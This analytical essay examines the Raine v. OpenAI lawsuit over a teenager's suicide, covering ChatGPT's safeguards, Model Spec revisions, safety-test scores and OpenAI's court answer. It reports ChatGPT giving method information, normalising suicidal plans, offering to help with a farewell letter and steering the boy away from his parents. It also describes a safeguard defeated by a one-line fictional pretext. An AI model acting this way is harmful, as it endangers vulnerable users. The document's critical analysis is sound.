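The parents' lawyers at Edelson PC argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations because it already stops others. ChatGPT declines requests for the full text of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about the company, because the book is under copyright. It also refused when Adam asked for a picture of a famous public figure. The lawyers quote a June 2025 hearing in a copyright case, at which OpenAI said that a model can learn in post-training not to provide an answer "even if it theoretically could". They conclude that the company had the means to intervene and "chose not to deploy them for suicide and self-harm conversations".

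These examples don't fully support the lawyers' claim that ChatGPT refuses copyright requests and stops the conversation. Both of the replies they quote decline a single request, and the one about the picture ends with an offer to help with something else. ChatGPT did the same with Adam on 21 March, when it first responded to his question with crisis resources. So OpenAI does seem to have trained it to refuse requests about suicide methods, but the training failed. That isn't much of a defence, since the company still had to make sure ChatGPT kept refusing.

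Judging whether a person is suicidal is also much harder than recognising a request for the text of a book, which ChatGPT can refuse without knowing anything about the user. Words that suggest suicidal intent may come from a novelist, a worried parent, a nurse or someone making a bleak joke. A person in danger may also ask something that sounds harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but carry a different meaning after earlier signs of distress.

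At ChatGPT's scale, even a low error rate would produce millions of false alarms. Suppose a system catches 90% of the 1.2 million users who show explicit signs each week and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find about 1.1 million people in danger and flag about 8 million others by mistake, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be false. These error rates are illustrative, and OpenAI has not published equivalent ones for users. If each alarm sent a conversation to a human reviewer, strangers would read millions of private conversations a week. Ending the chat instead would cut off many people who wanted to talk about grief or depression, including some with nobody else to tell.

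But the harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. Sending the police to the wrong house can do real harm, while showing a helpline number to a novelist does almost none. Refusing to explain a suicide method also does little harm, because a character in a story rarely needs instructions that would work in real life. The refusal doesn't require any judgement about who is asking, so the parents' comparison is a good one here: the request is much more like the request for a book.

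Adam's case was also clear-cut. He told ChatGPT about four attempts, sent photographs of injuries and gave a date for his death. A system that acted only after repeated, explicit signs in one account would raise far fewer false alarms than one that reacted to a single message. The difficulty of judging ambiguous messages may explain why OpenAI did not act in December, but it doesn't explain why the company did not act on 27 March or 4 April.

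### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI wrote in its August post that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT correctly mentions a suicide hotline when someone first expresses suicidal intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

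OpenAI did not explain why this happens. A likely reason is that after hundreds of messages, most of the text the model uses to generate a reply is the conversation itself, so the reply tends to follow the tone and content of earlier answers. If ChatGPT has already discussed a method as a technical matter, it is more likely to give another technical answer. A conversation can also exceed the amount of text the model can process at once, and the model may then lose access to its own earlier warnings.

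Starting a new chat does not necessarily help, because the new chat may not include the user's earlier statements of suicidal intent. Adam's ChatGPT had a memory feature that stored his tastes and beliefs, but it apparently did not reliably keep track of signs that he was in danger. OpenAI said in August that it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another. In May 2026 it announced short "safety summaries" that carry such warnings between chats.

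The lawyers quote the August post accurately but read more into it than it contains. Edelson PC write that OpenAI acknowledged that people actually use ChatGPT in long exchanges, but the post describes short exchanges as common. They also argue that OpenAI knew of the weakness and hid it. The company wrote only that it had "learned over time", which could mean before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 or after Adam's death. Internal test results and emails would show when OpenAI learned of the weakness, which bears directly on whether it failed to warn of a known risk.

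Later in the same filing, the lawyers call degradation a "distraction" from what they see as the real cause, OpenAI's decision to drop an earlier rule of refusing to discuss self-harm. Plaintiffs may argue both, and both may be partly true. But the quoted messages do not show a simple decline from good replies to bad ones. ChatGPT normalised a suicidal thought in December, early in the conversations about suicide, and gave a clear warning about an overdose on 27 March, after two reported attempts. Gradual weakening may have contributed, but it can't fully explain why a single sentence was enough to get past a safeguard on 21 March. The public excerpts also don't show where one chat ended and the next began, so it is impossible to tell how long any of these conversations had run.

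### The scores of 100% and 73.5%

The parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, cite the GPT-5 system card of 7 August 2025, a document in which OpenAI reported safety tests of its new model and also gave results for GPT-4o. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt tests in the category "self-harm/instructions", but 73.5% on dialogues with several rounds of messages. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated prompts and so created "the illusion of perfect safety scores".

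They misleadingly describe the scores as success rates for "identifying" self-harm instructions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) explains its harder tests. Another language model checks each reply for material that OpenAI's policy forbids, and the score is the share of replies that contain none. A score of 73.5% on such a test would mean that GPT-4o produced forbidden material in about a quarter of its replies, whether or not it had identified the danger.

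The tests also differed in difficulty. OpenAI says it built the harder set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The fall from 100% to 73.5% therefore reflects both longer dialogues and harder cases. To isolate the effect of length, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same request at the start of a chat and again after many messages.

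The figures are still awkward for OpenAI because they suggest that a model with a perfect result on simple questions could fail often on difficult ones, and a teenager who returns to the subject for months is a difficult case. They are weaker evidence of what the company did before it released GPT-4o, because the comparison was published almost fifteen months after that release, doesn't list every test from 2024, and doesn't establish when OpenAI first saw the lower score.

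### How later models have done

In an outside test from the same month, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and found a pattern much like the one in Adam's chats. ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour but then supplied detailed, personalised plans, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). It would also write a suicide letter to a child's parents on request. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges. The researchers were trying to obtain harmful answers, so the test shows what a persistent teenager could get from ChatGPT but not how often it gave such answers in ordinary use.

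Most of the figures for later models come from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o and was more than 95 percent reliable in longer, harder conversations. The detailed scores look less certain. OpenAI published results for two versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, in its October addendum, but gave different results for the same versions when it released GPT-5.1.

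| Model | Instructions: October figures | Instructions: later figures | Intent: October figures | Intent: later figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 80.5% | 85.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 89.0% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | None given | 95.0% | None given | 90.9% |

In both sets of figures, the October version did better at withholding self-harm instructions. It also did almost six points better on messages expressing intent in the first set, but showed no improvement in the second, so differences of a few points between models may reflect the test as much as the model. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, had become worse at handling self-harm prompts that included images.

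Progress since then has been uneven. On a newer set of hard self-harm cases, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant avoided producing forbidden material 83.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 93.6%, GPT-5.3 88.4% and GPT-5.5 Instant 87.8%. GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, therefore failed in about one hard case in eight. OpenAI ran these tests without the blocking systems that surround the model in ChatGPT, so users should see a lower failure rate.

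Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI also began testing with simulated users who hold extended conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, which is closer to how Adam used ChatGPT than a fixed list of prompts. In May 2026, OpenAI said its latest changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant when the warning signs were spread over several chats. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 40% to 60%. In the second case, two in five of those conversations would still lack the intended response.

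## Did OpenAI loosen its rules on suicide and rush GPT-4o's release?

In their original complaint, Adam's parents accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o without enough testing. In October 2025 their lawyers added a more serious allegation, that OpenAI deliberately removed protections for suicidal users in May 2024 and again in February 2025 because those protections cut conversations short. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a one-page news alert for the family's side, describes this change in the family's case as a move "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Proof of intent would help a claim for punitive damages.

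The new charge depends on three OpenAI documents about how ChatGPT should behave. Outsiders can check these documents, unlike the sealed chat logs, and the wording supports only part of the charge. OpenAI adopted a policy of having ChatGPT continue conversations about suicide. But it also banned the model from helping users harm themselves, and the February revision kept that ban. The charge that OpenAI rushed the launch is more plausible, though the evidence is mostly press reports, and much of it concerns other dangers.

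### The three documents

The earliest is the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI dated it July 2022 and used it in fine-tuning ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote it for people to use, and has explained that human reviewers followed such guidelines when rating sample replies, and that the model then generalised from their ratings. The other two are the first Model Spec, of 8 May 2024, and its revision of 12 February 2025.

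| Document | When a user asks for self-harm content | When a user speaks of suicidal feelings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse, in words such as "I can't answer that" | No instruction on the page that the parents' lawyers reproduce |
| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | Refuse, under a rule that users cannot override: the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Let the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources when applicable, and do not change or quit the conversation |
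| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | Refuse, under the same rule; tell the user that people care and can help; advise immediate help if danger is imminent | Acknowledge the feelings, encourage support or give crisis resources when appropriate, avoid normalising harmful behaviour, and never change or quit the conversation |

### What the 2022 guidelines covered

The parents' case depends on showing that OpenAI abandoned a strict rule. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, say the rule was in a list of seven kinds of "inappropriate content" that called for a refusal. One was self-harm, which OpenAI defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders. The lawyers conclude that ChatGPT had to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", even when a user expressed suicidal thoughts.

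That goes well beyond the definition. Someone who writes that he wants to die isn't asking for content that promotes suicide, and a reply urging him to call a friend doesn't promote it either. "Depicts", the broadest of the three verbs, could cover a story about a suicide or an account of a method, but it doesn't easily fit a conversation about feelings.

Other parts of the guidelines also suggest the narrower reading, since OpenAI evidently did not mean to rule out discussion of every topic on the list. Violence and political content were on the same list, but ChatGPT could give a user an argument for burning more fossil fuels, Fortune reported, and could describe the arguments of historical people and movements when asked about genocide or terrorism.

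The lawyers could still be right about what happened in practice. The only reply on the reproduced page is a stock refusal, and cautious reviewers may have rewarded it whenever suicide came up. The reviewers' ratings, or a sample of ChatGPT's answers from 2023, would show whether they did.

### The first Model Spec

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) called the Model Spec of May 2024 "a first draft". The draft, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), separates rules, which neither users nor software developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a rule, while the instruction not to change or quit a conversation about mental health is a default.

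In the draft, the ban on encouragement comes first and has the higher rank. The family's side describes the reverse. Edelson PC writes that OpenAI banned encouragement "only after" telling ChatGPT to stay in the conversation no matter what, and the news alert *Raine v. OpenAI* calls the ban a "secondary directive". When the lawyers quote the paragraph on mental health, they also stop one sentence before OpenAI refers the reader back to the ban.

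They call the two instructions an "unresolvable contradiction". OpenAI's examples show how a model could follow both. When a user asks about ways to die by suicide, the model declines and turns to what the person is going through. When a user writes that he might kill himself, the model sympathises, suggests a friend, relative or counsellor, and gives the 988 number. OpenAI marks as wrong a reply that changes the subject.

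A more serious gap in the draft is that OpenAI gave no instruction for a user who returns night after night. Each example is a single message and a single reply. Under these rules, a model could offer the same sympathy and phone number to someone reporting a fourth suicide attempt as to someone who had just mentioned a passing thought of suicide. The lawyers say Adam reported four attempts in two weeks.

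The draft also probably did not govern GPT-4o when the model came out five days later. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts came from documents it had already used in training. If the paragraph on mental health was one of those parts, OpenAI only published an existing practice in May 2024. If the paragraph was new, it could have affected ChatGPT only through later training. OpenAI's internal guidance from 2023 and early 2024 should show which is true.

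The amended complaint is inconsistent about the timing and the motive. Edelson PC say in their account of the facts that OpenAI dropped the refusal rule in May 2024, but in their design-defect claim they give the date as February 2025. They also say both that a hurried schedule forced OpenAI to write contradictory instructions in the May draft and that OpenAI chose the draft's wording strategically to keep users engaged. Only the second explanation fits the new charge, because the first describes carelessness.

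### The February 2025 revision

The lawyers also allege that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its 12 February version, does not name self-harm in its section on "disallowed content", which covers sexual content involving minors, dangerous information, private data and other categories. Itraises self-harm instead in a chapter headed "Take extra care in risky situations". Edelson PC conclude from this that OpenAI "no longer treated those subjects as categorically prohibited".

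But OpenAI kept the ban when it moved it. In the May draft, the ban appeared beside the rule against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction, and there was no list called "disallowed content" to remove it from. In February, OpenAI gave the ban its own heading, "Do not encourage self-harm", and "Platform" authority, the highest level, which the copyright rule also has. The lawyers' contrast between firm refusal for copyright and mere care for suicide therefore relies on a chapter title.

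The news alert *Raine v. OpenAI* overstates the change further. It claims that OpenAI downgraded the ban to an instruction to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm", and that ChatGPT could therefore help as long as death was not happening at that moment. That instruction is a separate rule in the same chapter as the ban on enabling self-harm, which is not limited to imminent harm. In the complaint, the lawyers acknowledge that the ban remained but argue that OpenAI knew it did not work.

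The February text was stricter in one respect. The May rule on dangerous information covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In February, OpenAI extended it to "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people, which seems to include instructions for suicide. The extended rule made no exception for "informational or historical" questions, so Adam's claim on 21 March that he was building a character should not have led ChatGPT to provide the details.

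In other respects OpenAI did loosen its approach. It listed "maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" first among its general principles, and changed "should not change or quit the conversation" to "should never". It also told the model not to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Edelson PC emphasise this last instruction, saying it left ChatGPT unable to find out whether a request was really about suicide. They attribute it to the hurried drafting of May 2024, but in the May draft OpenAI told the model to ask when a request was markedly unclear. The instruction against asking comes from the February text, where it is part of a rule on illicit behaviour. It also can't explain the last exchange on 11 April, because by then ChatGPT had told Adam that it knew what he was asking.

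In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it made the revision to let people customise the model and to protect "intellectual freedom", meaning the freedom to explore difficult or controversial ideas, while keeping guardrails against real harm. It did not mention longer conversations as an aim. A company would hardly announce such a motive, so the drafts and messages staff exchanged during the rewrite would be far better evidence of whether OpenAI had it.

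### Did ChatGPT follow these rules or break them?

If the lawyers' quotations are accurate, many of ChatGPT's replies broke the February rules by giving Adam information about methods, treating his suicide as settled and offering to help with a letter to his parents about his death. Edelson PC argues that the rules produced such replies. The firm reduces the guidance on mental health to three steps (acknowledge the emotion, reassure the user and keep the conversation going) and shows that the replies of 10 and 11 April follow that order.

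The resemblance is real, but the three steps leave out OpenAI's instructions to avoid normalising harmful behaviour and to guide people towards help. A better explanation may be that the model learned some of the guidance more thoroughly than the rest. Reviewers can reward warmth in almost any reply, while the limits matter in only a few. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it. If that happened here, the parents would have good evidence of a defective product or of carelessness, but weaker evidence of a deliberate choice. OpenAI can't rely on the ban to show that ChatGPT was safe.

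The parents' lawyers also point to what Adam did after 12 February. The news alert *Raine v. OpenAI* gives figures that are missing from the complaint:

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share containing self-harm language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
| April | 300 | 17% |

These figures show that the "tenfold increase" in the complaint refers to the share of messages, so self-harm did come to take up much more of what Adam and ChatGPT discussed. In January, 1.6% of a few dozen messages a day was less than one. In April, 17% of 300 messages a day was about 50. The moderation classifier flagged only about 20 messages a week, so the lawyers probably counted words to get these percentages instead of using classifier scores.

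The rise is terrible, but the figures don't show that the revision caused it. The alert has no figure for February. ChatGPT's first reported answers about methods came in January, before the revision, and a worsening crisis would have increased both the number of messages and the share about self-harm. ChatGPT also may not have changed on 12 February, since OpenAI wrote in the revision that the models then in use did "not yet fully reflect" it. A fair test would compare how successive versions of GPT-4o reply to the same messages, and would need OpenAI's record of when it released each version.

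### Should a chatbot stay in the conversation?

There is a clinical argument for the policy OpenAI adopted, whatever the company intended. Telling anyone about a suicidal thought is hard, and a person who is told "I can't answer that" may decide the subject is shameful and not raise it again, with a chatbot or with a parent. Crisis counsellors keep people talking, partly because an intense urge to die can pass. A chatbot that keeps talking might likewise help a user get through the night when nobody else is awake.

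The clinical argument for a firm handover starts from the fact that a counsellor on that call also judges how close the danger is and, if necessary, sends someone. A chatbot that only offers a place to talk may take the place of a person who could act. Edelson PC cite an open letter of 17 September 2025 in which a group of clinicians proposed a standard message for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would say that it is not human and cannot give the support the user needs, then direct them to someone they trust or to 988.

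That message is close to a reply that OpenAI had marked as wrong. In one of the bad examples in both versions of the Model Spec, the chatbot says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a helpline number. OpenAI did not explain its objection, though the reply expresses no sympathy. The clinicians evidently cared more about keeping users from mistaking a program for a source of care. Both concerns are reasonable, and a reply could meet both by being kind while focusing on directing the user to human help.

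Neither argument supports bringing back the 2022 rule, as the parents' lawyers want. Its stock refusal doesn't continue the conversation or give a phone number. That suits a request for a method, where any detail is dangerous, but it is a poor answer to a boy who says he has tried to kill himself. The two arguments also don't excuse ChatGPT's reply of 27 March, which asked Adam to let the chat be the first place where someone saw him. Continuing to talk with a suicidal person makes sense as a way of getting them to other people, and the case for it weakens the longer they go without reaching anyone else.

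OpenAI has kept its policy. Its *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October 2025, five days after the amended complaint, still includes the words "never change or quit the conversation". The company added guidance on indirect signs. When the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, the model should now respond as it would to an open statement of suicidal intent, even if the user has not mentioned suicide.

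OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles the company added in December for users aged 13 to 17. The model should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and take extra care with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. These principles address the worst of the replies to Adam quite directly, which suggests that the earlier text lacked something a teenager needed but is not evidence that OpenAI had removed a protection.

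### The launch in May 2024

The older charge is that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release. According to the law firm Edelson PC, Altman learned in the spring of 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, and he moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to 13 May. The firm says safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and Altman personally overruled them. Only the launch date is undisputed. The firm quotes no internal message or named witness to support its account of the original schedule, Altman's motive or his refusal to allow more time.

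The lawyers' best-known claim, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, comes from press reports. They quote an unnamed employee who said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch, and who added, "We basically failed at the process." They also say that OpenAI's preparedness team admitted the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". These remarks carry some weight because they come from inside the company and agree with each other, but a court would still want to hear from the people who made them.

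Even if every report is accurate, the link to Adam's death is uncertain. The lawyers themselves describe the preparedness team as evaluating catastrophic risks. OpenAI likewise says that its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind that team's tests, covers the risks of advanced capabilities, and it treats everyday model behaviour separately. Even with as much time as it wanted, the team might never have tested a long conversation with a depressed teenager. The parents would need to show that OpenAI cut a test of that kind, or that longer red teaming would have included one. The lower multi-turn scores OpenAI published in August 2025 suggest such a test could have exposed the weakness.

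More than seven months passed between the launch in May and Adam's first reported questions about suicide methods in January. This delay also weakens the parents' case, because a rushed review in May does not explain why the problem remained in January, which makes the rush look less like the cause of his death. But it hurts OpenAI's case too, because the company had those months to run the tests it had skipped, while hundreds of millions of people were using the product.

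The lawyers describe an "immediate exodus" of safety researchers after the launch. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the next day, but the lawyers quote no reason from him. Jan Leike resigned a few days later and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had helped to lead the Superalignment team, which worked on preventing future AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. His specific complaint was that the team lacked computing power for its research. William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because of shipping dates. In the quoted remarks, he was describing a pattern and did not mention GPT-4o. These accounts support the general picture that OpenAI put launches first, but they are weak evidence about its suicide safeguards.

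The complaint also mentions that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned five days later. This may affect how much a jury trusts him, but it happened six months before GPT-4o's launch and concerned his dealings with the board.

The lawyers quote only one reply about the resignations, which Altman gave in a conversation at the TED conference on 11 April 2025, the day Adam died. He said that people held "clearly different views" about AI safety and pointed to OpenAI's track record. He argued that the way to build safe systems was to release them and learn from feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". For some users the stakes were already high, and this general defence of early release doesn't address the allegation that the review of GPT-4o took a week.

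### Did OpenAI design ChatGPT to create dependence?

The lawyers at Edelson PC say OpenAI changed the rules and hurried the release to increase engagement, the time and attention that users give to a product. They name four features of GPT-4o that they believe OpenAI designed to make people depend on it: a memory that stored Adam's tastes and beliefs; a human-like manner, with "I" and "I understand" and a promise to be there with the "same voice, same stillness"; sycophancy; and a tendency to end replies with a question or an offer to continue.

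OpenAI chose at least some of these openly. In the May 2024 draft, it encouraged follow-up questions in live chats, such as asking whether the user wanted more detail, and by February 2025 it was describing the model's default style as warm and empathetic. The purpose is harder to establish. A follow-up question helps a student who has half understood a geometry proof, but it also makes the session longer. In its last message to Adam, ChatGPT asked what he was feeling at that moment, as a counsellor might have. Earlier that night, it had followed up indefensibly by offering to improve what he had photographed. The lawyers infer a plan to prolong sessions from replies like these, but they cite no document in which OpenAI set session length as a goal.

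In the February revision of its rules, OpenAI wrote that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)". The lawyers counter with OpenAI's 2025 admission that it had paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result.

They don't mention that the admission was about an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released two weeks after Adam's death, so he never used it. OpenAI made the admission at the end of April 2025 to explain why it was withdrawing the update, a few days after releasing it. The statement shows that OpenAI could make a model more flattering by mistake and fail to notice before release. The replies Adam received between December and April, if the lawyers quote them fairly, have much the same fault, so the update probably made an existing tendency worse.

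OpenAI says it does not want to keep users engaged for as long as possible, according to heise's *ChatGPT*, a report from the German technology site. The report contrasts the company with social networks, which earn more from advertising the longer people stay. Each ChatGPT reply costs OpenAI money to compute, so a subscriber like Adam, who sent 300 messages in a day, was expensive to serve. In 2026, OpenAI pointed to a commitment in the Model Spec to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

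The point about cost is fair but incomplete, because a subscriber who feels attached to a product is less likely to cancel, and investors value a company partly by how many people keep coming back. Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year after the launch. They also quote Altman's post of 14 October 2025, which announced a version of ChatGPT that could act like a friend for those who wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing". The lawyers see this as more of the same conduct. The post also suggests that many users liked GPT-4o's manner and asked for it back, which would give OpenAI a commercial reason to keep it without any plan to make people dependent.

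OpenAI has since measured users' emotional dependence on ChatGPT and tried to reduce it. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance, and that more than 170 clinicians contributed guidance. Adam's parents can argue from this improvement that a safer design was possible. Whether OpenAI intended users to become dependent is a question of how it chose between versions of GPT-4o in 2024 and early 2025. If its teams preferred a version because test users stayed longer or came back more often, the records of those tests would be the strongest evidence of intent that the parents could find.

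## How does OpenAI answer the allegations?

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, about a month after the amended complaint, and published a statement on the case the same day. It denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that if his use of ChatGPT did contribute, the fault lies at least partly with Adam for misusing it and with other people who failed to respond to his distress. Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from Adam's messages to ChatGPT, which his parents can't easily dismiss but which also show that ChatGPT had the same information while he was alive.

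According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, OpenAI and Altman entered a general denial, which California defendants can often use to dispute every allegation at once. That may explain why Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, could say that the company had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life", as quoted in NBC News' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI didn't owe him an explanation at that stage, though it chose to discuss other parts of the chats. Edelson's summary was also imprecise. He said ChatGPT gave Adam a pep talk and then offered to write a suicide note, but the amended complaint puts the offer at least a day before the final message.

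### More than 100 referrals

OpenAI's best-known claim is that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (Silberling, 2025) reports that the company counts these over roughly nine months of use. That would mean Adam first used ChatGPT in about July 2024, two months before his parents say he began using it regularly, so OpenAI may be including some occasional earlier chats.

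OpenAI's total combines two kinds of advice, and the company doesn't give a separate number for each in the words quoted. The *Washington Post*'s lower count of 74 is consistent with that total if all 74 were hotline alerts, as Storyboard18 describes them. But Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* calls them warnings against suicide. If the *Post* counted warnings of every kind, OpenAI's higher figure needs more explanation.

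Neither number is large compared with the volume of conversation. By the family's figures, ChatGPT sent Adam about 325 messages a day at the peak, roughly three times OpenAI's count of "more than 100" referrals for the whole period.

The family's lawyers point to what else ChatGPT wrote. One of them, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told Tuquero that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability when ChatGPT had given Adam instructions and was "the last thing that Adam talked to". This is a good reply, because an earlier referral does little to excuse practical help with a suicide, and OpenAI's total of referrals doesn't show how often ChatGPT gave both in the same conversation.

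The referrals also weaken OpenAI's argument that Adam's use of ChatGPT was "unforeseeable". The company had trained ChatGPT to refer suicidal users to help, and by its own count ChatGPT did so with Adam more than 100 times. OpenAI could argue that it expected people to mention suicide but not to work so persistently around the referrals. That claim is narrower, and it depends on how much effort Adam needed to get around them.

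### Adam's history and the people around him

In its answer, OpenAI writes that Adam described "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he used ChatGPT. The parents probably don't dispute the core of this, since their own filing supports it. It weakens any account in which Adam had no history of suicidal thoughts, started using ChatGPT for help with geometry, and became suicidal as a result.

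Even if Adam was already ill, his parents can still argue that ChatGPT made a vulnerable teenager's condition worse. OpenAI itself estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, which makes it hard to treat him as a rare case. Edelson responded to the defence as a whole by saying that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". How far an earlier illness breaks the link between a product and a death is a question of legal causation.

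OpenAI adds that Adam's reported attempts to reach people in his last weeks were "cries for help, which he said were ignored". Here the company attributes the claim to Adam, but in its list of defences it asserts the claim as fact, blaming the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". Messages Adam wrote in despair would not be enough to prove that, and OpenAI would also need witnesses who remember him asking for help.

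The clearest such episode in the parents' filing is Adam's account of trying to show his mother the mark left by an attempt. ChatGPT told him it was as if he could disappear without anyone reacting, according to the article in the AI Incident Database. ChatGPT may therefore have caused or strengthened some of his belief that people were ignoring him. Edelson makes a similar point in the family's reply, saying ChatGPT "counseled Adam away from telling his parents".

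OpenAI's use of the word "obvious" is odd, because any signs that Adam's relatives should have recognised would have been far plainer in his chats with ChatGPT, even if no employee was reading them. His mother says that at home he was withdrawn but his grades were improving. In the chats, he reported four suicide attempts and sent photographs.

### Information from elsewhere

OpenAI also says in its answer that Adam told ChatGPT he had obtained detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from at least one other AI service and at least one website devoted to the subject. OpenAI names neither in the passage that reporters have circulated.

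This could matter a good deal, depending on when Adam found the information. If he had it before January 2025, when ChatGPT reportedly first answered his questions about methods, then ChatGPT told him little he didn't already know. If he looked for it afterwards, ChatGPT may have prompted the search. His browser history and his account with the other service should show which came first, and his parents have had his phone since April 2025.

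Edelson did not address the other sources in the remarks that NBC News quoted, but the family's case suggests a reply. A website that describes a method can't assess a photograph of one person's preparations at half past four in the morning, and no website advised Adam against confiding in his mother. The defence is strongest against the allegation that ChatGPT supplied facts, and much weaker against the allegations about encouragement and isolation.

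### Harmless reasons

OpenAI says that Adam got around ChatGPT's warnings, and the company's terms forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. His parents accept that he gave innocent-sounding reasons for his requests, but say he learned to do this from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's argument has a weakness even if Adam thought of the fictional pretext himself. "Circumvent" suggests some skill or effort, but in the 21 March exchange that his parents' lawyers quote, he wrote one short sentence. A safeguard that a simple lie can defeat is a poor one, whatever one thinks of the person who lied. OpenAI would have a stronger case if the full logs show him trying one pretext after another and ChatGPT repeatedly refusing.

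### Context and testing

OpenAI objects that the parents quoted the chats selectively. It says its answer to the complaint supplied the missing context and limited how much sensitive evidence it cited publicly. The parents did quote selectively, and some of what they left out matters.

The family has responded by making more of the record public, limiting what stays under seal and letting the *Post* analyse the account data. Parents who feared that the context would hurt their case would be unlikely to do this, although they may have judged that the worst replies would look bad in any context. OpenAI has not yet published a passage that changes the meaning of any of the quoted replies. It has a decent reason not to, since doing so would probably expose more of Adam's private life.

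OpenAI responds to the charge of a rushed launch by stating in its answer to the lawsuit that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release. Edelson says the company ignored its two changes to the Model Spec and the evidence that it released GPT-4o "without full testing". OpenAI's testing claim could be one of its most useful, because the press reports of a hurried review mostly concern catastrophic risks and include little about tests with distressed users. Its value depends on whether "thorough" testing included long conversations. OpenAI also knew before Adam's death that attachment was a risk. It had written that users "might form social relationships with the AI" in a report that Tuquero quotes.

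### The terms of use

OpenAI's argument that Adam broke its rules drew more anger than any other part of its answer. The company cites its requirement that users under 18 have the consent of a parent or guardian, and Euronews (2025) reports its contention that Adam should not have been using ChatGPT without it. OpenAI also cites a rule against bypassing protective measures. Users must follow separate usage policies as well, which forbid using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", according to a passage from the filing quoted by PC Gamer. Under a clause limiting liability that the company also cites, users accept that they use ChatGPT "at your sole risk" and will not rely on its output as their only source of truth.

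Edelson called it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking the terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He has a point about the self-harm rule. If the rule is read broadly, anyone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal feelings breaks it, even though OpenAI trained ChatGPT to answer such people with sympathy and a helpline number. The rule makes more sense as a ban on seeking help to carry out a suicide, but then it covers only some of Adam's messages, and not the ones about his mother or his loneliness.

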